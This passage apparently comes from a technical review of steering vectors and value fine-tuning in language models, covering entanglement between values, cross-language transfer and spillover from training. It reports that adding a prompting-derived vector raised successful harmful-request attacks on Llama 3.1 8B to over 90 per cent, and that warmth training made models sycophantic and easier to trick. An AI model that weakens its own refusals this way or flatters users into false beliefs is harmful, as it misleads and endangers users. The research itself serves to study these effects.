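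The starting point was ordinary contrastive extraction, in which the model wrote one answer to each scenario that followed all the relevant values and one that violated them all. The resulting vectors for different values had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 with one another, depending on the model. Each vector also had a cosine of 0.89 to 0.99 with the overall difference between complying and violating answers. The vectors thus captured general compliance and very little about any particular value, as expected when the same pair of answers can count towards several values.

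The isolating method changes the pairs so that one prompt lists all the relevant values and the other omits one, such as confidentiality. The researchers keep the pair only if the first answer complies with confidentiality, the second doesn't, and both comply with at least half of the remaining values. This cut the average size of the cosines to between 0.09 and 0.45.

Noise may account for part of the drop by making some of the new vectors look more distinct than they are. Only 384 pairs passed the filter for Qwen, or about 18 per value. Random errors in different vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so if noise makes up half of each vector's squared length, the cosine between two vectors is half what it would be without noise.

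Mittal and colleagues then tested whether each vector controlled its own value. They divided the average change in the target value by the average size of the change in the others. This is roughly the inverse of the entanglement ratio, so higher is better. They also compared adding the same weighted blend of vectors in all 800 scenarios with blending only the vectors for the values relevant to each scenario. The last three rows of the table give the share of scenarios in which the answer complied with every relevant value.

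| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of cosine, ordinary pairs | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Average size of cosine, isolating pairs | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Change in target ÷ change in other values | −0.53 | −0.14 | 0.45 |
| Compliance without steering | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Same blend in every scenario | 61.9% | 63.9% | 62.6% |
| Only the scenario's own values | 60.2% | 65.9% | 61.6% |

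All three ratios are below 1, so the target value changed less than a typical other value, and in Qwen and Mistral the target moved in the wrong direction. Each ratio is imprecise because the test used only 16 scenarios per value. The targeted blends are more direct evidence because they use the vectors as a developer would. If each vector controlled its own value, choosing the relevant vectors should clearly beat adding the same mixture everywhere. Choosing them helped by two points in Mistral and hurt by one or two points in the other models. Phi had the best ratio even though its vectors overlap most, so less overlap did not go with better control.

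The isolating vectors were still useful for general compliance. A simple average of all the pairs, added in every scenario, raised compliance to 62.4, 66.1 and 66.2 per cent. When this was combined with a prompt that listed the relevant values, compliance reached 69.6, 75.2 and 72.6 per cent, compared with 67.4, 72.1 and 60.5 for the prompt alone. Only Phi's improvement over the prompt alone is too large to put down to chance.

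### What forced perpendicularity removes

Another option is to make the vectors perpendicular before using them. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* with directions for the Big Five personality traits. Extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, and neuroticism had cosines of −0.41 to −0.55 with the other four traits. Making all five directions strictly perpendicular removed these dependencies but caused a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", which the researchers don't quantify. They chose to separate only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

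They suggest that traits share meaning the model needs for coherent text, and that removing it pushes the activations into regions the model doesn't normally use. Geometry alone would also cause a loss. Based on the published cosines, the part of the openness vector perpendicular to the other four is about 65 per cent as long as the whole vector. Even after rescaling to full length, it would move the stream only 65 per cent as far along the original openness direction. Without a figure for the drop, we can't tell whether it was larger than the roughly 35 per cent expected from geometry.

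The workplace vectors are a more extreme case. To build their weighted blends, Mittal and colleagues took the vectors in order and removed from each one whatever it shared with those before it. Unlike the correction with G⁻¹, this procedure depends on the order, because the first vector stays unchanged. For the ordinary pairs, the later vectors kept only 5 to 30 per cent of their length. The procedure removed the common compliance signal, and when the researchers then steered with only the vectors relevant to each scenario, compliance fell 4 to 5 points below that of the unsteered models.

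Sometimes the data contain too few examples of the combination a developer wants. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to separate warmth from sycophancy by making their vectors perpendicular. This showed the two traits more clearly, but almost no training examples fell in the region for warm answers that aren't sycophantic. The method reduced interference between traits but didn't eliminate it. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes training the vector for each new trait while the model is already steered on the earlier ones. This greatly reduced the correlations between the vectors, but those correlations are only indirect evidence about the model's answers.

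### Why perpendicular vectors can still have joint effects

The correction with G⁻¹ guarantees a position in the residual stream at one layer. After that layer, the model applies many nonlinear steps before it produces a word. Suppose the tradition vector is (1, 0), the security vector is (0, 1), and a later neuron that makes the model more deferential has the output

max(0, x + y − 1)

where x and y are the two entries of the stream. If a prompt puts the stream at (0, 0), adding either vector leaves the neuron at 0, but adding both raises it to 1. If another prompt puts the stream at (0.5, 0.5), either vector alone raises the neuron to 1. The vectors are perpendicular, so G contains no overlap and the correction changes nothing. Yet depending on the prompt, they have no effect alone, the same effect, or an effect only in combination.

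A better correction would use a table of measured effects, E, whose entries give the change in one value in the model's answers per unit of push along one vector. The coefficients would then be E⁻¹w. G can replace E only if later layers read each value along exactly the vector used to steer it. Pan and colleagues tried to estimate such a table by scoring answers from 0 to 10 after small pushes. The effects were around 0.01 points per unit of push, no larger for the target value than for others, and their standard deviation across questions was almost twelve times their mean. They think more data would not solve the problem, because effects are proportional to the push only when it is below about 1 per cent of the length of the activations, while noticeable steering takes about 15 per cent.

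Direct tests confirm that removing overlap doesn't reliably remove side effects. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), the researchers took a vector for one behaviour and subtracted its component along the direction for a second behaviour:

ṽ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ / ‖u‖²) · u

The vector for the targeted behaviour was adjusted to be perpendicular, at every layer, to the direction for the untargeted behaviour. The new vector still produced the targeted behaviour, but it could still induce the untargeted one too.

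*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tests the relation between vector similarity and side effects more broadly, in Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Significant side effects occurred at every level of similarity, and in most of the tests ordinary cosines predicted almost none of the variation in new cases. Cosines explained 16 to 23 per cent of the variation after whitening, which rescales the space so that directions in which activations always vary a lot count for less. Overlap therefore helps predict side effects, but far too weakly to replace measuring them. Cosines can also overstate side effects, as with the nervous and careless vectors in *PERSONA*, whose side effect was much smaller than their cosine suggested.

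The overlap can depend on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports pairs of attributes whose vectors are nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so intervening at a different layer changes how the attributes interfere. The climate vectors were more stable, with similar cosines in neighbouring layers.

A vector perpendicular to the original does not necessarily do the same job. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors that improve reasoning, trained two new vectors constrained to be perpendicular to the original, and neither matched its performance.

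*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* tests five nearly perpendicular vectors and finds both shared and separate effects. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration changed the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but their own measures by only 0.52 and 0.40. The five vectors still differed in the kind of action they produced. Under the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of the model's tool calls ran code, while under the tool-use vector 88 per cent were web searches. A test that recorded only how independently the model acted would not have shown this difference.

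## Whether steering effects hold across prompts, formats and languages

A developer who extracts a steering vector for tradition from one set of dilemmas will use it with other wordings, in other languages and under other system prompts (the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation). If the vector changes an underlying value, its effect should hold in all these contexts, a requirement that the concept of measurement invariance makes precise.

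Configural invariance requires steering to shift the model's answers to the same dilemmas in every context. Metric invariance also requires the relative sizes of those shifts to match, so if one dilemma shifts twice as much as another in English, it must do so in Korean. A steering effect is a difference between two scores, so each dilemma's intercept cancels out, and researchers can compare effects across contexts without scalar invariance. They need scalar invariance only to compare final levels, for instance to make a model equally traditional in both languages. None of the three levels requires δ, the distance that steering moves the model along the value, to be the same in every context. A vector could satisfy metric invariance and still move the model twice as far in English as in Korean.

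### One behaviour, many questions

Early steering studies mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each question. They used 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about a single behaviour, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred next week. At each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. They then fitted a line to the seven differences and called its slope the steerability, which is negative when the vector shifts the model away from the intended behaviour.

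In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions. Answer labels explained part of this. The extraction data were balanced between "A" and "B" and between "Yes" and "No", but the vectors often worked better when the desired answer had one label rather than the other, and the better label varied by dataset. Correcting for the unsteered model's preference for a label doesn't help, because the label also affects how far steering moves the answer. In the factor model, the label changes the loading as well as the intercept, so metric invariance fails for a reason unrelated to the behaviour.

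*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeats the analysis on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst, which is what a vector with no systematic effect would produce. If the effects in a dataset follow a normal distribution and a third of them are negative, their standard deviation is 2.3 times their mean, so the average effect is a poor predictor of the effect on any single question.

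They also extracted each vector with seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples and the answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects were similar. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer analysis of the same experiments, compared the effects question by question. Datasets that were easy to steer with one vector were mostly easy to steer with the others. The effects on individual questions were much less correlated across vectors, and some correlations were negative. Two vectors with the same label and average effect can therefore change different answers. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming configural invariance, although the experiments varied the extraction prompt and not the test prompt.

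### What directional agreement predicts

Braun looks for the cause in the examples behind each vector. Every pair of examples gives one activation difference Δₖ, and the steering vector v is the mean of these differences. Directional agreement is their average cosine similarity with v:

agreement = mean of (Δₖ · v) / (‖Δₖ‖ ‖v‖)

If all the differences Δₖ have the same length L, their agreement with their mean v simplifies to ‖v‖ / L, because the mean of Δₖ · v is v · v. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, so their mean is shorter. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as v, which implies an agreement of about 0.5, with the shared direction accounting for about a quarter of the difference's squared length. In the least steerable datasets, a typical difference was more than four times as long as v, which implies an agreement of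 less than 0.25 and a share of about 6 per cent or less.

Suppose dilemmas about religious holidays give the difference (1, 2), and dilemmas about obeying one's parents give (1, −2). The mean is (1, 0), and the agreement is 0.45. Steering with the mean moves the model along the first coordinate, which the two topics share, and omits the second, which is larger in magnitude for both. Such low agreement would suggest that "tradition" covers several related directions and that no single vector can represent it well.

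Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger effects and with fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The link with larger effects arises partly because higher agreement makes v longer and Braun did not rescale it. The link with fewer reversals is better evidence, since lengthening v doesn't by itself change the sign of an effect.

Low agreement can have other causes, however. In the standard extraction method, the two examples in a pair also end in different answer letters. That difference changes sign at random from pair to pair, so it cancels in the mean but still lowers agreement. Agreement can also rise without making steering more reliable. When the extraction prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, the differences agreed much more closely, perhaps because the instruction added the same component to every pair. Yet for all seven extraction methods,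 steering still moved between 29 and 43 per cent of questions the wrong way. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one extraction method, but not for choosing between methods.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extend the analysis to six newer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

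SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

The ratio's correlation with steerability ranges from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, and it is still 0.74 after correcting for differences between datasets. Directional agreement predicts steerability almost as well. The vector's length again enters into both the ratio and steerability, but in a check on the personality datasets, the ratio predicted steerability better than its separate parts did in five of the six models.

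In artificial activations where the true direction was known, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the extracted vector matched that direction, and at −0.01 with how much the directions overlapped with one another. A developer could use the ratio to check whether a tradition vector matches the direction for tradition, but not whether the vector will also change obedience. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions.

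### New instructions around the same questions

The reversals above occurred without any change of context. Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and steered the models with vectors extracted without those instructions. Behaviours that were easier to steer under the original prompts were mostly easier to steer under the new ones too. The rank correlation between a dataset's original and new steerability was 0.89 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. However, the effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen, which a rank correlation does not show because it compares only the order of the datasets.

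Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This relation was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer), but it is inconvenient for developers, who usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

### Intrinsic and prompted values

If prompts change how well a vector works, a vector extracted from a model's unprompted answers may differ from one extracted when the model is told to hold a value. Han and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector for ten Schwartz values. For each value, a model answered real user queries once with an empty system prompt and once with a system prompt, drawn from 500 variants, that told it to prioritise the value. They used contrastive extraction to get an intrinsic vector from the first set of answers and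 a prompted vector from the second.

The two vectors for a value point in partly similar directions. The researchers isolated the common part by taking the main axis of the plane that the two vectors span, which is the direction halfway between them if they have equal length. In Qwen 2.5 7B, two principal components explain 72.5 per cent of the variance among the ten shared axes, compared with about 22 per cent for ten unrelated directions, and the axes group roughly as Schwartz's four higher-order categories predict. The parts of the vectors that remain after the shared part is removed do not form a circle. The shared axes provide some of the better geometric evidence for a small number of value dimensions, although they cover only ten values and the two components omit more than a quarter of the variance.

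The researchers then steered the same model with vectors from English data and tested it in five languages. The table gives the average rise in the target value's score, first on the 6-point PVQ and then on free-text answers to a version of the PVQ. GPT-4o rated the free-text answers from 0 to 10.

| Test and vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ, intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.37 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.29 |
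| PVQ, prompted | 2.44 | 1.49 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.95 |
| Free text, intrinsic | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Free text, prompted | 1.12 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 0.78 |

Every average is positive, so the average effect has the same direction in every language, but its size varies. The prompted vector raised the questionnaire score 1.8 times as much in Spanish as in Chinese, which could reflect differences in the loadings, in how strongly the vector pushes the model, or in how far scores could rise before reaching the top of the scale. The intrinsic vector's effects on free text vary least across languages. But each figure averages ten values, so opposite differences between languages on two values could cancel out.

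Steering effects vary more with format than with language. On average, the vectors moved the questionnaire score by 35 to 44 per cent of its range and the free-text score by about 10 per cent. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, and the comparison favours the questionnaire because the researchers chose a layer and strength that worked well on it. Even so, a developer who judged the vectors by their questionnaire effects would probably overestimate their effect on ordinary text.

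Both vectors also had the expected effects on less familiar tests, which supports convergent validity. They moved answers to dilemmas towards the target value, as judged by a language model. On the real user questions in *Value Portrait*, they raised the steered model's ratings of answers that matched the target value. In a benchmark built on text-based games, the power vector increased power-seeking and rule violations, and the benevolence vector reduced both.

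The prompted vector is slightly stronger overall, but part of its strength has little to do with values. After the researchers removed everything it shared with the intrinsic vector, it kept 73 per cent of its effect on the questionnaire and 50 per cent of its effect on free text. After the same step, the intrinsic vector kept 27 and 49 per cent, and in Korean it lowered the questionnaire score by 0.58. When steered towards achievement, the model often used the words "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted vector, and "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector. The prompted vector seems to make the model name the value more often, which raises its questionnaire score.

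Subtracting each intrinsic vector from its prompted counterpart shows what prompting adds. The ten differences resemble one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48, so much of what prompting adds is the same for every value. Campbell and Fiske would call this a method effect, and here it looks like general obedience to instructions. Adding the average difference to Llama 3.1 8B, under a system prompt urging it to answer harmful requests, raised the share of successful attacks from 13.3 to 97.2 per cent on one set of requests and from 23.8 to 90.4 per cent on another. A developer who steers towards tradition with a prompted vector may therefore also weaken the model's refusals, and would not notice if they measured only the ten values.

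### Chinese social values in six languages

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines individual values in more detail, using twelve Chinese social values that range from prosperity and patriotism to integrity and friendliness. A DeepSeek model wrote dilemmas on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, each with one option that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it. Two annotators approved each of the 14,400 dilemmas that were kept, and reviewers checked the translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Many of the options that sacrifice a value involve nepotism, abuse of power or personal gain, so several of the twelve are closer to agreed norms than to contested values.

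The steering vector is the usual mean difference, scaled to length 1 and added at the half of the layers where the two options differ most. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the probability that Qwen3 8B chose the option upholding the value.

| Value | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 5.6 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| Rule of law | 15.6 | 8.5 | 29.2 | 21.7 |
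| Integrity | 8.8 | 13.6 | 17.9 | 13.7 |
| Patriotism | 3.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Freedom | −0.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

The average effect of steering looks fairly stable across languages, but the effects on individual values vary. For the rule of law, steering added 8.5 points in English and 29.2 in Japanese. A ceiling effect can't explain this difference, because the unsteered model started between 63 and 67 per cent in all four languages. Nor can a general increase in responsiveness in Japanese, which would raise every effect by a similar factor. The Japanese effect is 3.4 times the English one for the rule of law, 1.3 times for integrity and about equal for patriotism. Each figure is based on about 200 dilemmas, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the largest of these gaps.

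This is evidence against an equal effect across languages, but it doesn't fully settle whether metric invariance holds. The vectors may have been extracted separately in each language, in which case the intervention itself changed. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues applied vectors from the Chinese dilemmas in five other languages, and the scores rose in all of them. This agrees with the results from Han and colleagues' English vectors. The direction of an effect usually carries over, but its size is much less dependable.

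Such comparisons are harder in the other three models because some scores were already near the maximum before steering. The researchers also asked each model how closely the upright option resembled its own choice. In Mistral 7B, steering raised this score by 19.9 points in Chinese and 1.8 in Russian, but the unsteered scores were 63.6 and 91.4, so the Russian score had little room to rise. Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest model, gained only 1.3 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B gained 18.1 points in Russian, but the same table lists a gain from 81.7 to 106.4 for a competing method, which is impossible if the score is a percentage of the maximum. The Russian results for Llama therefore need checking.

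Scalar invariance appears to fail even before steering. In one dilemma, a county governor can approve a resort that may damage wildlife habitats, because local governments should be free to choose their own path. Unsteered Mistral rated its agreement at 0 out of 4 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Adding the same amount of "freedom" in each language would leave such gaps, so a developer who wants equal final levels would have to set the steering strength separately for each language. The researchers tuned the strength only on Chinese and used the same setting for every language.

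Steering also improved free-text answers to 371 questions from a Chinese safety benchmark, with gains in all four categories. But the benchmark measures harmlessness, so the result is better evidence that steering made the answers safer than that it strengthened commitment to the rule of law or equality.

### From abstract descriptions to concrete choices

A value vector might also work for general statements and fail for particular cases, or the reverse. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined this for ten values, including equality, patriotism, individualism and curiosity, in six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, they collected 800 short texts that interpret abstract sentences, and half of the texts were about the value. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that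 predicts the scores from the activations, and used its weights as the steering vector.

The probes were trained only on abstract descriptions of values, but each also responded more to stories about its value, and to the reasoning behind decisions based on it, than to those about other values. Steering with the probes changed whether the model judged a concrete event to be related to the value and which of two actions it chose, but not whether it judged an abstract description to be related to the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as anchors that steering can't move.

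A simpler explanation, which the researchers also discuss, is that the abstract questions were too easy. The model was almost certain about each description, and half of the descriptions were relevant, so the average probability of "relevant" stayed near 50 per cent. The concrete tests excluded cases with such extreme answers. If steering raised the logit of "relevant" by 1 in both tests, a probability of 50 per cent would become 73 per cent, but a probability of 99.9 per cent would become only 99.96 per cent. The same internal shift would therefore look large in the concrete tests and be almost invisible in the abstract ones. Repeating the comparison with logits, or with equally ambiguous abstract descriptions, would show whether any difference remains.

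Only the choices between actions are direct evidence of value dispositions. A model that finds equality throughout a story has become more sensitive to the topic, but it may not favour equality any more than before. The transfer to choices is still encouraging, because it shows that a vector derived from definitions can affect decisions that don't require naming the value.

### Error or a real feature of values

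Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations. If swapping the answer labels "A" and "B" reverses a model's apparent commitment to tradition, that tendency is not a value in this sense. Either the measurement or the steering vector is faulty.

Some variation between situations may be part of having values. A person can follow tradition at a wedding and ignore it at work without being inconsistent, because the situations raise different considerations. When Dang and colleagues steered Qwen towards self-expression, it moved towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas but towards survival values in legal ones. This breaks configural invariance if both sets of dilemmas measure the same thing. But the model could have learned that courts call for more caution than offices, in which case a single steering vector would not suit both settings.

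It is harder to say whether differences between languages count as errors. Xu and colleagues used dilemmas that keep the same content in translation, so the facts of the case can't explain the 21-point difference for the rule of law. That difference is an error if an assistant should have the same values everywhere, but it might be acceptable if the model should adapt to each language community and the difference matches how people there weigh the rule of law. The study did not test whether it does.

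Researchers can partly work out whether variation in steering effects comes from the value or the method without settling what a model ought to do. If it comes from the value, it should persist across new paraphrases and in both free text and forced choices, and it should depend on features of the situation that people consider relevant. If it comes from the method, it should depend on labels, templates or answer order. Tan and colleagues began this work by calculating how much of the variation in steerability the answer labels explain. The labels explained a large share in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

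The decisive experiment would measure the full table of steering effects, item by item, in each language, format and system prompt. None of these studies does this, and none fits a factor model with equal loadings or equal intercepts to steered answers from several contexts, so it is unknown whether spillover is stable across contexts. A tradition vector that also raises obedience in English might instead raise security in Korean, and a correction calculated from the English results would then subtract the wrong value.

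## What training on one value does to the others

Fine-tuning offers a separate check on whether values share dimensions. A steering vector has an effect only while it is being added to the residual stream, and the experimenter chooses its direction. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the experimenter chooses the examples but not the internal change that training makes to fit them. If tradition and obedience share a dimension, training a model on tradition should also raise obedience, and steering vectors extracted before training should predict the effect.

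The reasoning is simplest for one small training step. Let g_A be the gradient for value A, which lists how fast the training loss for A rises with each weight, and let g_B be the gradient for value B. A step of size η that reduces the loss for A changes the loss for B by about

ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

If the gradients for values A and B point in similar directions, training on A also trains B, while if they are perpendicular, B stays the same. This is only a first approximation, because real fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps. The gradients also depend on the examples. If texts that praise tradition tend to praise obedience too, a model trained on them will learn both values, even if it could represent them separately.

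### A table of 49 trained and 66 tested values

In October 2026, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured such transfer on a large scale in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. Many of these values concern how an assistant should answer, for example by avoiding padding or fixing only the code a user asked about. A few are closer to contested values, such as helping with legal but risky choices that mainly affect the user.

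The researchers trained four base models, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 8 and 30 billion, on one value at a time. They used two methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce 5,000 synthetic answers that uphold the value.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from 4,000 pairs of existing answers to make the one that better fits the value more likely than the other. Only 49 values had enough pairs, so the main comparisons use those 49.

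They then tested every trained model on 11,188 scenarios, each of which sets two of the 66 values against each other. A language model judged how well each answer fitted the value in question. Let a be the original model's average score for a value, from 0 to 1, and a′ the score after training. The transfer score is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises

G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on respecting a user's autonomy. If training on another value raises the score to 0.7, the transfer is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, a quarter of the possible gain. If that training lowers the score to 0.45, the transfer is −0.15/0.6 = −0.25, a quarter of the possible loss.

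Training changed the values it targeted, with average effects of 0.26 to 0.42 depending on the model and method, but it also changed other values considerably. For Qwen 3 8B trained with DPO, the average effect on the target was 0.33, and the average size of the effects on other values was 0.18, more than half as large. Each value appears in about 340 scenarios, so chance can't explain most of the effect on other values.

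Each scenario involves two values that support different actions, so a gain for one normally means a loss for the other. Training that strengthened all 66 values equally would hardly show in the table. The table is therefore poorly suited to finding a general factor like the one Petrova and Burden reported across models.

### How well activation vectors predict transfer

Before training, Liu and colleagues used contrastive extraction on generic example answers to compute an activation vector for each value. The cosine similarity between two vectors correlated with transfer between the two values at 0.45 (a rank correlation, averaged over models and methods). Similarity between the values' written descriptions correlated at only 0.05, so someone who used the wording of a constitution to predict which values would change together would do little better than guessing. Comparing the text of the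 example answers worked better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as comparing activations.

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank order. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, cosines predicted a similar share of steering side effects after whitening. The correlation supports the idea of shared structure but leaves most of the transfer unexplained.

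The researchers give 0.89 as the ceiling for this kind of prediction. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on A may change B more than training on B changes A. To find the ceiling, they averaged the two directions and correlated the result with the original table. If the two directions correlate at r and vary equally, this gives

ceiling = √((1 + r) / 2)

A ceiling of 0.89 implies that r is about 0.58. This ceiling is a generous limit, because the averaged table contains half of the original, so the ceiling would be 0.71 even if the two directions were unrelated.

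Transfer tables from different models trained by the same method correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, but tables from the two different methods correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same base model. Among these four models, the effect of training one value on the others therefore depended more on the training method than on the model. A prediction made without knowing the method is unlikely to do much better than 0.6 to 0.7, which makes 0.45 look more respectable.

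The training examples are one likely reason for the difference, since all models trained by one method saw the same examples. But when Liu and colleagues extracted vectors from the actual DPO pairs, they predicted transfer only slightly better, and the gain could be due to chance. They suggest that the generic examples contrast more sharply and so give cleaner vectors.

Agreement across models and training methods averages 0.84 for the similarities between vectors and 0.76 for the transfer tables. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence that models share a value space. Some of the agreement must come from giving every model the same definitions of the values. The agreement also doesn't show that the space has few dimensions, because models could agree on every angle whether it had two dimensions or sixty.

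Overlap between values may help a model keep to them. The researchers trained Qwen 3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, then gave each trained model a conversation containing an answer that violated one of its values and asked it to continue. Models kept to their values more reliably when the six vectors were more similar (a correlation of 0.43). This may be because training on six similar values repeats nearly the same training, so the model learns it better. Still, a developer who picks values that can be adjusted separately may end up with a model that keeps to each of them less reliably.

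### Why four groups are not four dimensions

Liu and colleagues also sorted 266 values, collected from conversations with Claude, by the similarity of their vectors in Olmo 3.1 32B. They describe four groups:

- Attunement covers healthy relationships and users' emotional growth.
- Rigour covers careful reasoning, objectivity and good execution of tasks.
- Stewardship covers the long-term welfare of society and consideration for third parties.
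- Integrity covers professional norms and intellectual honesty.

The groups come from k-medoids, a method that picks k central values and assigns every other value to the nearest one. They were tested on whether training on values in the same group has similar effects on other values. They scored 2.61 standard deviations above random groups of the same sizes, compared with 0.95 and 1.62 for two earlier taxonomies. The groups therefore reflect similarities in the effects of training that the earlier taxonomies mostly miss.

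However, the number of groups is an input to k-medoids, which returns four groups when a researcher asks for four, even from random points. The researchers compared the quality of two to eight groups on the smaller set of values, but the best number of groups need not equal the number of dimensions. Four groups spaced along a line need one dimension, four at the corners of a square need two, and four at the corners of a triangular pyramid need three. Schwartz's four higher-order groups, for example, need only two. Values within a group can also differ in many other ways.

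Groups can also be unstable when the underlying arrangement is not. The similarities between the 266 vectors correlated at 0.82 between Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen 3 8B, but the two models' groupings agreed at only 0.24 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. Twelve values spaced evenly around a circle show how this can happen:

1. Put values 1 to 3 in the first group, 4 to 6 in the second, 7 to 9 in the third and 10 to 12 in the fourth.
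2. Move every boundary along by one, so that the first group is 2 to 4 and the last is 11, 12 and 1.
3. Both groupings fit the circle equally well, and the similarities between the values have not changed at all.
4. The adjusted Rand index between the groupings is only 0.19.

One would expect low agreement if the values form a continuum without natural gaps, because the boundaries between them would then be largely arbitrary, like those between named colours on a spectrum.

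The transfer table itself would give a better count of dimensions. A researcher could count the independent patterns in its 49 rows that are stronger than those in shuffled copies of the table, as in parallel analysis.

### The cost of training for warmth

The clearest example of unwanted transfer comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote the answers in real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. In one test, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

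On plain factual and medical questions, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. The paper's abstract cites increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than the average on plain questions.

General damage from training is an unlikely cause. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than those of the original models.

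The results of cold training fit better with warmth and accuracy being two separate tendencies than with their being opposite ends of one dimension. If they were opposite ends, cold training should have made all three models more accurate. Only Llama 3.1 70B improved noticeably, while Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o stayed about as accurate as before, though the original models may already have been fairly cold, leaving little to change. Warm training still links the two tendencies, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others.

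If so, different training examples should weaken the link. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this on a related side effect: warmth training makes models easier to trick into harmful answers. They rewrote the user's side of the conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies, so that warmth no longer went together with agreement. This reduced the harm to safety in tests on four models. At least part of that harm therefore comes from the data, and developers can avoid that part without giving up warmth.

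### Inducing fifteen values

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight open-weight models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception. They combined the training with a system prompt telling the model to express the value. Inducing creativity also increased innovation, inducing justice increased fairness, and inducing honesty increased respect and transparency. These pairs are weak evidence that distinct values are linked, because a language model labelled the answers and could easily apply both "creativity" and "innovation" to the same passage.

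Inducing any of the values made the models show more empathy and validate users more. Inducing empathy, honesty or legality also made them refuse harmful requests more often, while inducing creativity made them refuse less often. Creativity lowered refusals even more than deception and violence did, but the comparison is uneven because the models expressed deception and violence in under 10 per cent of their answers. In *PERSONA*, which used a different intervention, steering towards inventiveness also made unsafe answers somewhat more common.

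However, most of these changes in instruction-tuned models probably come from the prompt. In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the target value appeared in 2.8 per cent of answers before either training or the prompt, 4.5 per cent after training alone, 42.9 per cent with the prompt alone and 48.8 per cent with both. Training alone had a larger effect in the base models. Arora and colleagues measured refusals and validation with training and the prompt combined, so their results show the combined effect of inducing a value, but not how much of it comes from training.

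### Emergent misalignment

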